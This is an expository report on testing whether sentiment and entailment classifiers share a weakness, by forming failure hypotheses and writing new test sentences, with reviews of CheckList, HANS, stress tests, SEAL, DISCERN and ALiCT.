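# Testing whether text classifiers share a weakness, using new sentences written from a failure hypothesis

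## Sentiment, entailment and the test procedure

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. When a classifier mislabels a sentence, a person can sometimes suggest which feature of the sentence caused the mistake. If that explanation is right, the classifier should also fail on other sentences with that feature, and other classifiers might too. Researchers can test both ideas by writing new sentences with the feature, working out the correct label for each, and running them through the original classifier and then a different one.

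Much of the published work on this uses two tasks, sentiment classification and entailment classification.

### The two tasks

In sentiment classification, the label describes the writer's attitude. "I liked every single minute of this film" is positive, and "I didn't like a single minute of this film" is negative. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) uses that pair to illustrate negation. Its dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains 11,855 sentences from movie reviews, divided into 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive.

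SST-2 is the two-label version of this dataset. It drops the neutral sentences, which leaves 6,920 for training and 1,821 for testing. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) includes SST-2 among its nine language tasks and lists 67,000 training items for it, so that version apparently counts phrases as well as whole sentences.

IMDB, the other common sentiment dataset, consists of whole reviews. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* provides 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. According to a secondary listing, *IMDb Movie Reviews*, negative reviews score 4 or less out of 10 and positive reviews score 7 or more, so lukewarm reviews are missing. Neither dataset has a label for text in the middle, which causes trouble later because some of the most interesting test sentences fall there.

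Entailment classification, also called natural language inference, labels the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. This report calls the second the "hypothesis sentence" to distinguish it from hypotheses about why a classifier fails. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) defines the label as entailment if the hypothesis sentence is necessarily true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it is necessarily false whenever the premise is true, and neutral if neither condition holds.

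Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The sentence "There are animals outdoors" follows from it. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might or might not be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used these examples in their instructions to the online workers who wrote SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but never the photo, and wrote one new caption for each of the three labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people then chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the answer counted as correct in scoring. About 2% of those pairs had no majority.

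Some of that disagreement comes from the task itself. Suppose one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by tying both sentences to a single photo, but did not claim to have removed it.

MNLI is the successor to SNLI. Williams and colleagues collected its 433,000 pairs in much the same way, but took the premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. Test items from those five are called "matched", and test items from the other five are called "mismatched".

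### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models

There are two common ways to get a classifier for these tasks today, and they differ in where the classifier's habits can come from.

One is to fine-tune an encoder, a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers. The standard example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built at Google. BERT first goes through pre-training on a large body of unlabelled text, mostly by filling in words that the researchers have hidden. At this stage it has no idea of "positive" or "entailment". To make a classifier, a developer adds one output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples. An entailment pair goes in as a single sequence, with a marker between the two sentences. Another marker sits at the very front, and the network's final list of numbers for that marker, C, stands for the whole input. The new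 layer has a table of weights W, with one row per label, and the label probabilities are

softmax(C Wᵀ)

where softmax is the function that converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the smaller version of BERT, C has 768 numbers, so a three-label task needs only 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights on top of the roughly 110 million already there. Training adjusts all of them, though, old and new. The result is a separate classifier for each task, and everything it has learned about the labels comes from the labelled examples.

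The alternative is to prompt a large language model without retraining it. The user writes an instruction, lists the allowed labels and pastes in the text, and the model generates its answer as text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot prompting, where the prompt has only an instruction, from few-shot prompting, where it also has some solved examples (typically 10 to 100 in that paper). Prompting can use far less labelled data than training a classifier. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), which covers German climate news, BERT was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the language model had eight in its prompt.

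If BERT learned a weakness from the MNLI labels, a second encoder fine-tuned on the same data could have learned it too. A prompted model did not go through that fine-tuning, although it might have learned something similar from its much larger training text.

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, points out that the owner of a fine-tuned encoder can store its files and run it again unchanged, and that the encoder gives a probability for every label. A language model behind a company's interface often returns only the label, and it can change when the company updates it, so anyone who tests one should record the version and the date.

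### How high accuracy can hide a shortcut

The usual way to judge a classifier is to set aside part of the data before training, then measure the trained classifier's accuracy on that held-out part. This catches a classifier that has only memorised its training examples, but it can miss other weaknesses because the held-out items come from the same source as the training items.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain the problem with a toy example in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. If the held-out pictures follow the same layout, all three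 rules give the right answers, so you have to move the shapes around to find out which rule the network uses.

Position in this example is a shortcut, meaning a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. Text datasets have shortcuts too, and some come from the way people write the items. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives an example from SNLI whose premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. For the contradiction, the worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding "not" is a quick way to make something false. For the neutral sentence, the worker added a purpose, "to help provide for her family", which the caption neither confirms nor denies. If enough workers write contradictions by adding "not", the word predicts contradiction even without the premise. It also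 predicts contradiction in the held-out pairs, since the same pool of workers wrote those under the same instructions.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) argues for comparing a classifier's accuracy with that of a classifier that receives only the hypothesis sentence. This is a tougher comparison than blind guessing, which gets a third of the items right when the three labels are equally common. A hypothesis-only classifier has no premise to infer from, so any accuracy it achieves above a third cannot come from inference.

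Shortcuts can also go undetected because the cases that expose them are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test set has 10,000 pairs, and that in 200 of them every word of the hypothesis sentence also occurs in the premise. If entailment is the right answer for 180 of those 200, a classifier that always answers "entailment" for such pairs, regardless of what the sentences mean, gets 20 wrong. Those errors lower its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

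*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the odds of contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high for pairs that contain the word "never" as for pairs that don't. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this alone does not show whether a BERT model trained on MNLI relies on the word. Testing whether a model uses such a shortcut requires changing the input and observing the output.

### Two running examples

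The sentiment example, "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't," comes from CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language classifiers that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). The correct answer is positive or neutral, because a plane that wasn't awful may still have been mediocre. Socher and colleagues make the same point about "The movie was not terrible." The last three words of the CheckList example reverse the writer's expectation, so "negative" is clearly wrong, but a classifier that relies on the word "awful" would give that answer.

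The entailment example has the premise "The judge called the lawyer" and the hypothesis sentence "The lawyer called the judge." It comes from HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). Both sentences use the same words, but the caller and the person called have swapped places, so the premise does not entail the hypothesis sentence. The right label could be neutral, because the lawyer may have called the judge on another occasion, or contradiction, if the reader takes both sentences to describe one phone call. McCoy and colleagues accept either label, so only "entailment" counts as an error.

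### The procedure

The test has six steps, and the order matters.

1. **Observe a failure.** The first classifier, the one in which the weakness turns up, answers "negative" to the sentence about the plane.
2. **State a failure hypothesis.** This is a statement of which inputs the classifier gets wrong, in which direction, and because of which feature. For example: it answers "negative" when a writer expects something bad and the end of the sentence reverses the expectation, because the bad word decides the label and the reversal has little effect.
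3. **Write new items.** A test item is a sentence or sentence pair together with its expected answer. "We expected the soup to be bland, but it wasn't" has the suspected feature and shares little else with the original. The set also needs control items, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, and it was", where going by the bad word gives the right answer. That control and the original sentence form a minimal pair: two items that differ only in the feature under test.
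4. **Check the labels and the edits.** A person, or a language model in the role of judge, confirms that each expected answer is correct. Changing "plane" to "train" should leave the answer as it was (a label-preserving edit), while changing "but it wasn't" to "and it was" should alter it (a label-changing edit). Either kind can go wrong.
5. **Run both classifiers.** The second classifier gets exactly the same items as the first, with the same scoring. The main number for each is the failure rate, the share of items in a set that it answers wrongly.
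6. **Compare.** If the second classifier also fails on items made from a weakness found in the first, the weakness transfers.

The hypothesis has to come before the new items, because a reason written after seeing the results can be made to fit almost anything. The items are also checked before the run, because a wrong gold label looks just like a classifier error, and a tester who already knows the results will be tempted to scrutinise only the inconvenient items.

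Steps 5 and 6 require only a classifier's answers. Ribeiro and colleagues count this as an advantage of their tests, which can be run on a commercial system whose training data and internals are unavailable.

The closest published parallel is probably the pipeline of Ravuru and Srivastava, though it starts from training examples rather than an observed mistake. A language model proposes surface patterns found in those examples and writes each one as a small piece of code that can check any sentence for it. After statistical filtering, another language model makes minimal edits to sentence pairs, removing a pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a separate language model confirms that the meaning is preserved. The edited pairs then go to BERT and to RoBERTa, a similar encoder. From there, the logic is much the same.

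### Why the original sentence is not enough

Skipping steps 2 to 4 and giving the failing sentence straight to the second classifier would be far less work, but it wouldn't show whether the two classifiers share a weakness. If the second classifier also answers "negative" to the plane sentence, the two may be wrong for different reasons. One might rely on "awful" and ignore the ending. The other might treat "wasn't" as a bad sign wherever it appears, or might have trained only on movie reviews and handle sentences about planes badly. A correct answer would be just as inconclusive. The second classifier could have the same weakness but get this sentence right because of some quirk of the wording, and if it is a large language model, its training text may even have included this published sentence.

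New sentences can separate these explanations because they keep the feature named in the failure hypothesis and vary the rest. If the problem is with planes, a classifier should have no difficulty with the sentence about the soup. Classifiers with either of the other two problems would give the same answer on the original sentence, but different answers on "I thought the plane would be wonderful, but it wasn't", which is negative. One that ignores the ending will go by "wonderful" and answer "positive", while one that treats "wasn't" as a bad sign will correctly answer "negative".

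The same applies to the judge and lawyer example. Perhaps the classifier labels the pair "entailment" because legal words tend to appear together in its training data, rather than because of word overlap. The pair "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse" keeps the overlap and the swapped roles but has no legal words. A control pair such as "The judge called the lawyer and the doctor" and "The judge called the lawyer" also keeps the overlap, but "entailment" is the correct label. A classifier that relies on overlap should get the nurse and pilot pair wrong and the control pair right.

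The new sentences need to vary in wording for the test to work. A hundred sentences of the form "I thought the ___ would be awful, but it wasn't" would mostly test that one phrasing. A second classifier that failed on all of them might still correctly classify every other way of saying that something turned out better than expected.

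## What makes a failure hypothesis testable

"The classifier has trouble with expectations" doesn't help much in writing new sentences, though it is a reasonable remark about the plane sentence. Two people could write quite different tests from it, and neither could say beforehand which answers would prove it wrong.

### The four parts

A testable failure hypothesis has four parts: the condition on the inputs, predicted wrong answer and suspected feature already introduced, plus a scope. The four parts for each of the two running examples are as follows.

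| Part | The plane sentence | The judge and lawyer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: which inputs the classifier gets wrong | The writer expected something bad, and the end of the sentence reverses that | The hypothesis sentence repeats the premise with the two people swapped |
| Predicted wrong answer | "Negative" | "Entailment" |
| Suspected feature: what causes the error | A strongly negative word, such as "awful" | Complete word overlap |
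| Scope: how far the claim reaches | Single sentences on any topic, with any wording of the reversal | Any two people, and any verb that can be true in one direction only |

The condition has to be precise enough that two people would mostly agree on whether a sentence meets it. The last row limits which verbs can be used because "The judge met the lawyer" entails "The lawyer met the judge".

The condition and the suspected feature are easy to confuse. "I thought the plane would be late, but it wasn't" meets the condition, but "late" is much milder than "awful". If strongly negative words cause the errors, the classifier should do better on sentences like this. If it fails just as often, the condition may still be right, but the explanation is doubtful.

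A classifier with two labels can give only one wrong answer for each input, so predicting that answer adds little to a failure hypothesis. Predicting the wrong answer adds a lot with the three labels of entailment, as the stress tests below show. A hypothesis about the exact words "but it wasn't" is easy to confirm but not very interesting. Widening it to cover every kind of reversal makes it more useful but also more likely to be false.

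### What falls short

A single failing example doesn't identify the condition that causes the failure, which is why the plane sentence alone fitted several explanations. A cluster of errors narrows the possibilities, but it only shows where the errors occur. If a classifier does badly on reviews of dentists, the cause could be medical vocabulary, sarcasm, or patients who describe a painful visit and then recommend the dentist anyway.

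A list of influential words lacks something else, a condition that separates the failures from the successes. Tools such as LIME estimate which words in a text affected the classifier's answer. For the plane sentence, such a tool might highlight "awful", which gives a candidate for the suspected feature. But it might also highlight "awful" in "I thought the plane would be awful, and it was", which the classifier gets right.

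A general capability such as "negation" is too broad to be a testable hypothesis, though it is probably the most tempting substitute for one. A classifier that ignores "wasn't" and one that treats it as a bad sign are both bad at negation, but only the first gets the sentence about the wonderful plane wrong. Similarly, people often blame language models' failures on "a tokenisation error" or "a reasoning failure". *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) treats these as informal labels that become hypotheses only once someone specifies what to change and which comparison would show the effect.

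### Sorting errors by hand

One way to get a failure hypothesis is to read a classifier's mistakes. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sampled 100 pairs that a leading MNLI classifier of the time had got wrong and sorted them by likely cause. Among the errors from MNLI's matched set, they attributed 29% to word overlap, 13% to negation and 12% to missing knowledge of the world. Another 26% had no obvious cause, and in 6% the right answer was unclear even to people, so about a third of the errors produced no usable hypothesis.

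Their negation category has nearly all the parts of a testable hypothesis. Strong negation words such as "no" and "not" make the classifier answer "contradiction" when the right answer is neutral or entailment. In one of their examples, the premise reports dwindling enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King*, and the hypothesis sentence states that it is "no longer enthusiastically attended". The classifier answered "contradiction", but the right answer is entailment.

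Naik and colleagues tested this on a large scale by adding "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis sentence in the MNLI development set. The addition is always true, so the gold label stays the same. Accuracy on the matched items, averaged over six classifiers, fell from about 70% to 47%.

The classifiers' wrong answers make this weaker confirmation than it first appears. Naik and colleagues found that false "neutral" answers increased, but false "contradiction" answers did not. They suggest that the extra words mattered more than the "not", because the added words reduced the overlap between the two sentences.

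Another of their tests supports this. They added "and true is true", which contains no negation, and average accuracy fell to about 53%. So about 17 of the 23 percentage points were lost without any "not". A tester who looked only at accuracy would have credited the wrong hypothesis. "Not" may still cause errors in ordinary sentences, since the added phrase is odd and unrelated to the rest of the pair. The six classifiers also predate BERT, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest.

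The same paper has an example of scope. Naik and colleagues retrained one simple classifier on pairs with the "false is not true" ending, and its accuracy on that test rose from 51% to 69%. When they changed the ending to "green is not red", accuracy was 49%, because the classifier had learned to ignore one phrase.

This complicates a method described in a survey, *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020). To find out why a classifier fails a stress test, Nelson Liu and others had proposed training it on part of the test. If it then labels the rest correctly, its original training data presumably lacked examples of that kind. If it still fails, it may be unable to learn the phenomenon. But when all the test items share a phrasing, success on the rest may show only that the classifier has learned the phrasing.

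### Describing groups of errors

Reading errors by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) took the texts that a classifier got most badly wrong, grouped similar ones together, and used GPT-3 to label each group. Most of the labels were topics. For a Yelp review classifier that was 95% accurate overall, they included "Dentist reviews" (88% accuracy), "Frozen custard reviews" (83%) and "Waterfront business reviews" (72%).

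These results are hard to interpret. There were only 11 waterfront reviews, so 72% accuracy means three mistakes. Rajani and colleagues also measured accuracy on the same evaluation set that had supplied the errors, so some of the drop comes from having selected those errors. GPT-3 tended to give generic labels like "restaurant reviews" to groups of more than 25 texts. In some groups, such as "terrible food", the classifier was right and the gold labels were wrong.

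The most specific hypothesis in the paper comes from a case study in which a person browsed the errors. Many of the worst errors were on reviews by customers who had expected a bad experience but had a good one. This hypothesis is nearly the same as the one about the plane sentence, though it comes from a different classifier and a different kind of text.

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) tries to make the descriptions more precise. One language model describes a group of texts with an above-average error rate. A second model then checks which texts inside and outside the group fit the description. The first model revises the description, up to five times, until it fits more than 80% of the texts inside the group and fewer than 20% of those outside.

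The first draft of the description for one group of news articles was about articles that "discuss legal and regulatory challenges" in technology. The final version was about legal and regulatory issues that "are debated". Menon and Srivastava see the word "debated" as the improvement, though it is a small one. When a language model used the revised descriptions to write 1,000 extra training examples, accuracy on the news dataset reached 83.4%, compared with 81.0% with the first drafts. On the other two datasets, the difference was less than half a percentage point.

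In a study with 24 participants, people who read the descriptions correctly judged whether new texts resembled an error group 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only examples from the group. This is decent evidence that a description is more useful than examples. But the 80% and 20% thresholds measure how well a description fits the group, which also contains texts that the classifier got right, so a description could meet both thresholds and still be unrelated to the errors. Menon and Srivastava leave to future work whether such biases transfer between classifiers.

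*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) presents PREMISE, a method that looks for combinations of words that are more common in errors than in correct answers. In the paper's toy example, a system that answers questions about pictures fails on "How many ducks are in the picture?" but not on "Are there many ducks playing?" The combination of "how" and "many" is associated with failure, while "ducks" appears in both questions and is left out of the pattern. To avoid thousands of overlapping patterns, PREMISE keeps a pattern only if adding it shortens the total description of the data, counting the length of the pattern itself. A pattern can also include alternatives, such as "what" together with any one of "color", "colors" and "colour".

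Hedderich and colleagues ran PREMISE on two systems that answer questions about pictures. Both had error patterns for counting, but only the older one, Visual7W, had them for colours and positions. The counting errors are an early hint of a shared weakness, although the two systems were built for different versions of the task and answered different questions.

Word patterns work very well as conditions in a failure hypothesis because a program can check them, as it can with UNMASK's coded patterns. They are less useful for explaining why a system fails. For example, a system that fails on "how many" questions may be unable to count, or it may have seen too few number words as answers.

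### Asking people and GPT-3.5 to explain single errors

In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) ran the experiment that most closely resembles forming a hypothesis from one failure. They fine-tuned two classifiers, BERT and the much larger Llama 2 7B, on each of three datasets: IMDB, MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question).

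They were interested in confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.65. To get more of them, they automatically altered the texts with TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms, and DeepWordBug, which changes individual characters. They checked 100 altered texts by hand and found none whose correct label had changed.

GPT-3.5 and 168 paid participants then wrote two kinds of hypothesis. In *abstraction*, they explained an error they had been shown. In *extrapolation*, they took an existing explanation and proposed a different possible cause on the same topic that might lead to errors nobody had seen yet.

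The conference version of the paper, by Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) under the same title, illustrates both. TextFooler changed "I'm honestly so sad" to "I'm honestly so dejected", and the classifier labelled the new sentence "positive" with a confidence of 0.94. The abstraction was that less common word choices caused the error, and it led to a new text beginning "Dejected doesn't even begin to describe my state of mind." The extrapolation was a small step, to the word "despairing", which is also uncommon and gloomy. It led to a sentence about farmers watching their crops wither.

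Lippmann and colleagues also print their prompts. For abstraction, they gave GPT-3.5 the original text, the altered text and the name of the task, and told it that a classifier had confidently given the wrong answer. They suggested meaning, grammar and specific words as possible causes, and asked for a specific hypothesis followed by the reasoning. For extrapolation, they supplied the first hypothesis and asked for a new one. For generation, they asked for one new text that fitted the hypothesis, with a label.

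The prompts contain neither the correct label nor the classifier's wrong answer, so GPT-3.5 could only guess at one of the four parts, the direction of the error.

The participants had similar instructions, plus two worked examples. One example changed "story" to "narrative" and "refusing" to "unable". The sample answer gave "narrative" as the cause and did not address the other change, so it taught participants to pick one explanation without ruling out the obvious alternative.

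Lippmann and colleagues added the new texts to the training data, enlarging it by 2%, and retrained the classifiers. They then altered the test set with the same two tools and counted confident errors again. For comparison, they also retrained the classifiers on the original errors with corrected labels. The table shows the reduction in confident errors, averaged across both classifiers and both tools, calculated from the paper's counts.

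| Dataset | Corrected labels only | Texts by GPT-3.5 | Texts by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 6.2% | 27.7% | 43.7% |
| IMDB | 8.1% | 23.8% | 18.7% |
| QNLI | 9.6% | 18.8% | 2.6% |
| All three | 8.0% | 23.4% | 21.7% |

The 2024 version gives the overall reductions as 22.37% for GPT-3.5 and 15.78% for people, and the introduction of the 2025 version repeats those figures. The 2025 results section instead gives 23.43% and 21.68%, which match the table above. The older figures are close to those obtained by adding up all the errors before calculating the percentage (22.4% and 15.4%). That method gives the most weight to the settings with the most errors, including QNLI, where people did worst, whereas weighting all settings equally nearly eliminates GPT-3.5's lead.

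The larger difference is between tasks. The best result came from people, whose texts reduced confident errors from 952 to 418 on MRPC with BERT and TextFooler. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed. On QNLI, with the same classifier and tool, the texts by people increased confident errors from 1,923 to 2,028, or 5.46%. Lippmann and colleagues report that several participants had not fully understood the task. The participants cost $1,072 in total, and GPT-3.5 cost $46 for the same number of hypotheses and texts.

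The experiment measures whether a classifier improves after retraining on the generated texts. It doesn't test a second classifier on those texts, so it doesn't measure whether a weakness transfers between classifiers. The experiment is also only indirect evidence that the hypotheses were correct.

In a side experiment in the 2025 version, Lippmann and colleagues created known weaknesses in a simpler classifier by removing training reviews that contained certain positive or negative words. They then wrote accurate descriptions of these weaknesses and had the language model generate texts from them. Training on these texts reduced confident errors by 74% to 81%. But it also reduced them by 55% in a classifier with no planted weakness, and by 31% in one that had lost training reviews at random. Some extra training texts evidently help whether or not the hypothesis behind them is true.

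### A vague hypothesis and a sharp one

In another example from Lippmann and colleagues, a film review complains that stock footage is "used in a haphazard manner". TextFooler changed "haphazard" to "thoughtless", and the classifier misclassified the review. The example doesn't include the correct label or the classifier's answer, so suppose the review is negative and the classifier answered "positive".

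According to GPT-3.5, replacing "specific adjectives" contributes to the error, because "thoughtless" may change how the director's skills come across. Almost every review contains specific adjectives, and the explanation includes no predicted answer, so it's hard to imagine a result that would count against it. According to the participant, something haphazard can be intentional, whereas "thoughtless" suggests unwillingness. This describes how a person reads the two words, but it doesn't explain why a classifier would change its answer.

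The extrapolations differ more. The participant suggested swapping words that are similar but don't always mean the same thing, such as "bad" for "evil". Someone then wrote a review calling a film's effects "straight up evil", which could be a fair test. GPT-3.5's explanation was the word "hypocrite", which doesn't appear in the printed passage, and the resulting text describes a film's two-faced hero. A hypocritical character doesn't make a film bad, so the text has no clear sentiment label.

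A more precise version might be: "The classifier labels short negative reviews as positive when 'thoughtless' is the main criticism, because it treats the word as praise. This happens whether the word describes the acting, the editing or the script." Anyone could write twenty test sentences from this version, and if the classifier labeled all of them correctly, that would refute the hypothesis.

### Rival hypotheses

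A specific hypothesis can still be wrong, and at least two others could explain the same failure. Perhaps "thoughtless" did not cause the error, and the classifier had relied on "haphazard" as its main sign that the review was negative. Or perhaps it has learned nothing about the sentiment of uncommon words and needs a familiar negative word to get the answer right. All three explanations predict the original error, but they predict different results on new sentences.

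| New negative text | "Thoughtless" counts as praise | The classifier needs "haphazard" | Uncommon words have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same review with "careless" | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The same review with "slipshod" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "The script is thoughtless and boring" | Wrong | Right | Right |

Each column has a different pattern, so the three answers together would be evidence for one explanation over the others. In practice a tester would want many sentences for each row, and would count words in the training data to check that "careless" is common and "slipshod" is rare. The third row is the least certain, because even if the classifier treats "thoughtless" as praise, "boring" might outweigh it. More than one explanation could also be true, and then the answers may match none of the columns.

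Naik and colleagues had the same problem with opposites. They built contradictory pairs such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", and even the best classifier got only 36% of the matched items right. Reliance on word overlap could explain this failure even if the classifiers knew their antonyms. The two sentences share every word except one, and on average about 86% of the errors were false "entailment" answers, which is what such reliance would produce.

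Two kinds of new sentence pair would help to separate these explanations. The first keeps the opposites but has much less overlap, such as "Anna loves the Cinderella story" and "That fairy tale about the glass slipper is one Anna hates". If the classifier stops answering "entailment", overlap probably caused the error. Both sentences need to be about the same person, because the right answer for "I love the Cinderella story" and "She hates that fairy tale" is neutral. The second kind keeps the overlap but has no antonyms, such as "Anna bought the red car" and "Anna bought the blue car", where both sentences describe her only purchase. A classifier that relies on overlap should still answer "entailment" for this pair.

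### Newer descriptions written by language models

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and later models explain errors better. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' explanations with human notes on 297 faulty outputs from text-generation systems. GPT-4o identified the same problem as the annotator in 66% of cases, and the smallest model tested did so in 31%. The annotators had skipped outputs with more than one problem. Explaining a classifier's error is also arguably harder, because a bad translation or a repeated link is visible in the output, while a wrong answer of "negative" doesn't show what caused it.

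Two methods from 2026 address gaps in the earlier work, though they examine language models' answers in general, not sentiment or entailment classifiers. *ProbeLLM* (2026) deals with SEAL's tendency to group failures by topic. Before grouping the failures, it adds a description of how each answer was wrong, so questions on different subjects can end up in the same group. It then gives contrasting pairs, as well as typical failures, to the model that names the group.

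*TRUE* (2026) comes closer to having all four parts. Its descriptions name the affected step, the relevant piece of the input and a supposed cause. It then tests the cause by adding the suspected difficulty to problems the model had solved and removing it from problems the model had got wrong.

Testing also matters because a language model may propose a hypothesis without using the failure it was shown. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) had models propose rules for recognising things like truthful hotel reviews and funny Reddit posts, given either labelled examples or only a description of the task. With simple prompting, GPT-4o's best rules averaged 68.6% accuracy on new items, with or without the examples.

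Those rules were about familiar subjects, not a particular classifier's mistakes, but the same thing could easily happen here. Negation and sarcasm are well-known problems for sentiment classifiers, so a model might give one of them as the explanation whatever sentence it is shown. A simple check is to ask the same model for likely weaknesses without showing it the failure. If its explanation of the plane sentence is on that list, the explanation may still be true, but the model would probably have suggested it for any sentiment classifier.

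## How a failure hypothesis becomes new test sentences

A failure hypothesis describes a set of sentences that mostly don't exist yet, so a person or a program has to write them. Researchers have done this with word lists, formal rules and language models. These methods produce quite different sentences. They also get gold labels from different sources, which determines how much checking the sentences need afterwards.

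### Templates and word lists

CheckList, the tool that supplied the plane sentence, starts with a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as negation, vocabulary or handling names, and the columns are three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a set of short sentences with known labels that test one behaviour. The plane sentence belongs to one of these sets. In an invariance test, the tester edits existing text without changing its correct label, such as by replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline, and the classifier's answer should stay the same. In a directional expectation test, the edit should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the sentiment score more positive.

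Invariance and directional tests compare the classifier's answers before and after the edit, so they don't need gold labels, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled tweets. But a classifier that gives the same wrong answer both times passes an invariance test. A failure hypothesis predicts a particular wrong answer, so a minimum functionality test usually suits it better.

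To write a template, the tester starts with a sentence like "I didn't love the food" and replaces some of its words with slots to get "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." The tester lists words for each slot, and a program fills in every combination. Four negations, eight verbs and twenty things would give 640 sentences. The tester chooses one label for all of them. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong label applies to every sentence, and a mistake in a word list affects every sentence that uses it.

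CheckList can suggest words for the lists. The tester hides a word, as in "I really {mask} the flight", and RoBERTa suggests words that fit, such as "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". A person then has to sort these by sentiment, because RoBERTa only predicts which words are likely to appear there. For synonyms and antonyms, the tool can combine RoBERTa's suggestions with WordNet, a database of word meanings.

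The four parts of a failure hypothesis fit fairly easily into a template and its scoring. The template's fixed words express the condition, one slot holds the suspected feature, and the range of words in the other slots reflects the scope. The predicted wrong answer goes into the scoring. Because classifiers trained on SST-2 can't answer "neutral", Ribeiro and colleagues counted a positive probability between one third and two thirds as neutral. Under this rule, such a classifier passes on the plane sentence if it gives "positive" a probability above one third.

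They also ran a user study in which 18 people with some experience in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. A third of them had no help, a third had a list of capabilities, and a third had the list plus the template tools.

| Average per person | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
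| Sentences per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs rated 3 or more out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the extra bugs came with the list of capabilities. Templates made each test about forty times as large but added less than one bug per person, a small difference for groups of six. Someone who already has a failure hypothesis knows what to test, so templates probably help mainly by making the failure rate more precise, and only for the phrasing in the template.

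### Formal specifications

*Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that descriptions in ordinary language are too ambiguous for a program to decide whether a sentence fits them. The paper's tool, ALiCT, replaces the descriptions with two kinds of rule. A *structural predicate* selects sentences from a labelled dataset, for example those with fewer than ten words and a neutral label. A *generative rule* then changes the selected sentences by joining phrases or replacing one with another.

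For the capability that the plane sentence tests, the predicate selects every negative sentence in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The generative rules add "I agreed that" or "I thought that" to the start of each sentence and "but it wasn't" or "but I didn't" to the end, so each original produces four new sentences. The old label and the rule determine whether the new label is positive or neutral, so nobody needs to read the new sentences to label them.

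ALiCT then makes some of the sentences longer. It compares their grammatical structure with that of a large collection of ordinary sentences to find places where another word could go, then uses BERT to generate candidate words. For example, it expands "Or both" into "Or both ways" and "Or both things". It accepts a word only if it is the right part of speech, has neutral sentiment, and leaves a sentence that still satisfies the original predicate. It doesn't expand the phrases that the generative rules added.

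According to Lee and colleagues, the resulting sentences are much more varied than those from earlier tools and reveal more failures for 22 of the 25 capabilities tested. Each specification took less than three minutes to write, although the patterns came from existing templates.

Lee and colleagues also say they can guarantee that every generated sentence fits its capability, but the paper's examples make this hard to accept. One of them, "I agreed that the movie was bad but it didn't", is ungrammatical and doesn't clearly reverse anything. Longer reviews could produce worse sentences. A negative sentence such as "The jokes never land" would become "I thought that the jokes never land but it wasn't" (an invented example). A classifier that labels this negative may not have missed a reversal, because the sentence may not contain one. So finding more failures doesn't necessarily provide more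 evidence for the hypothesis.

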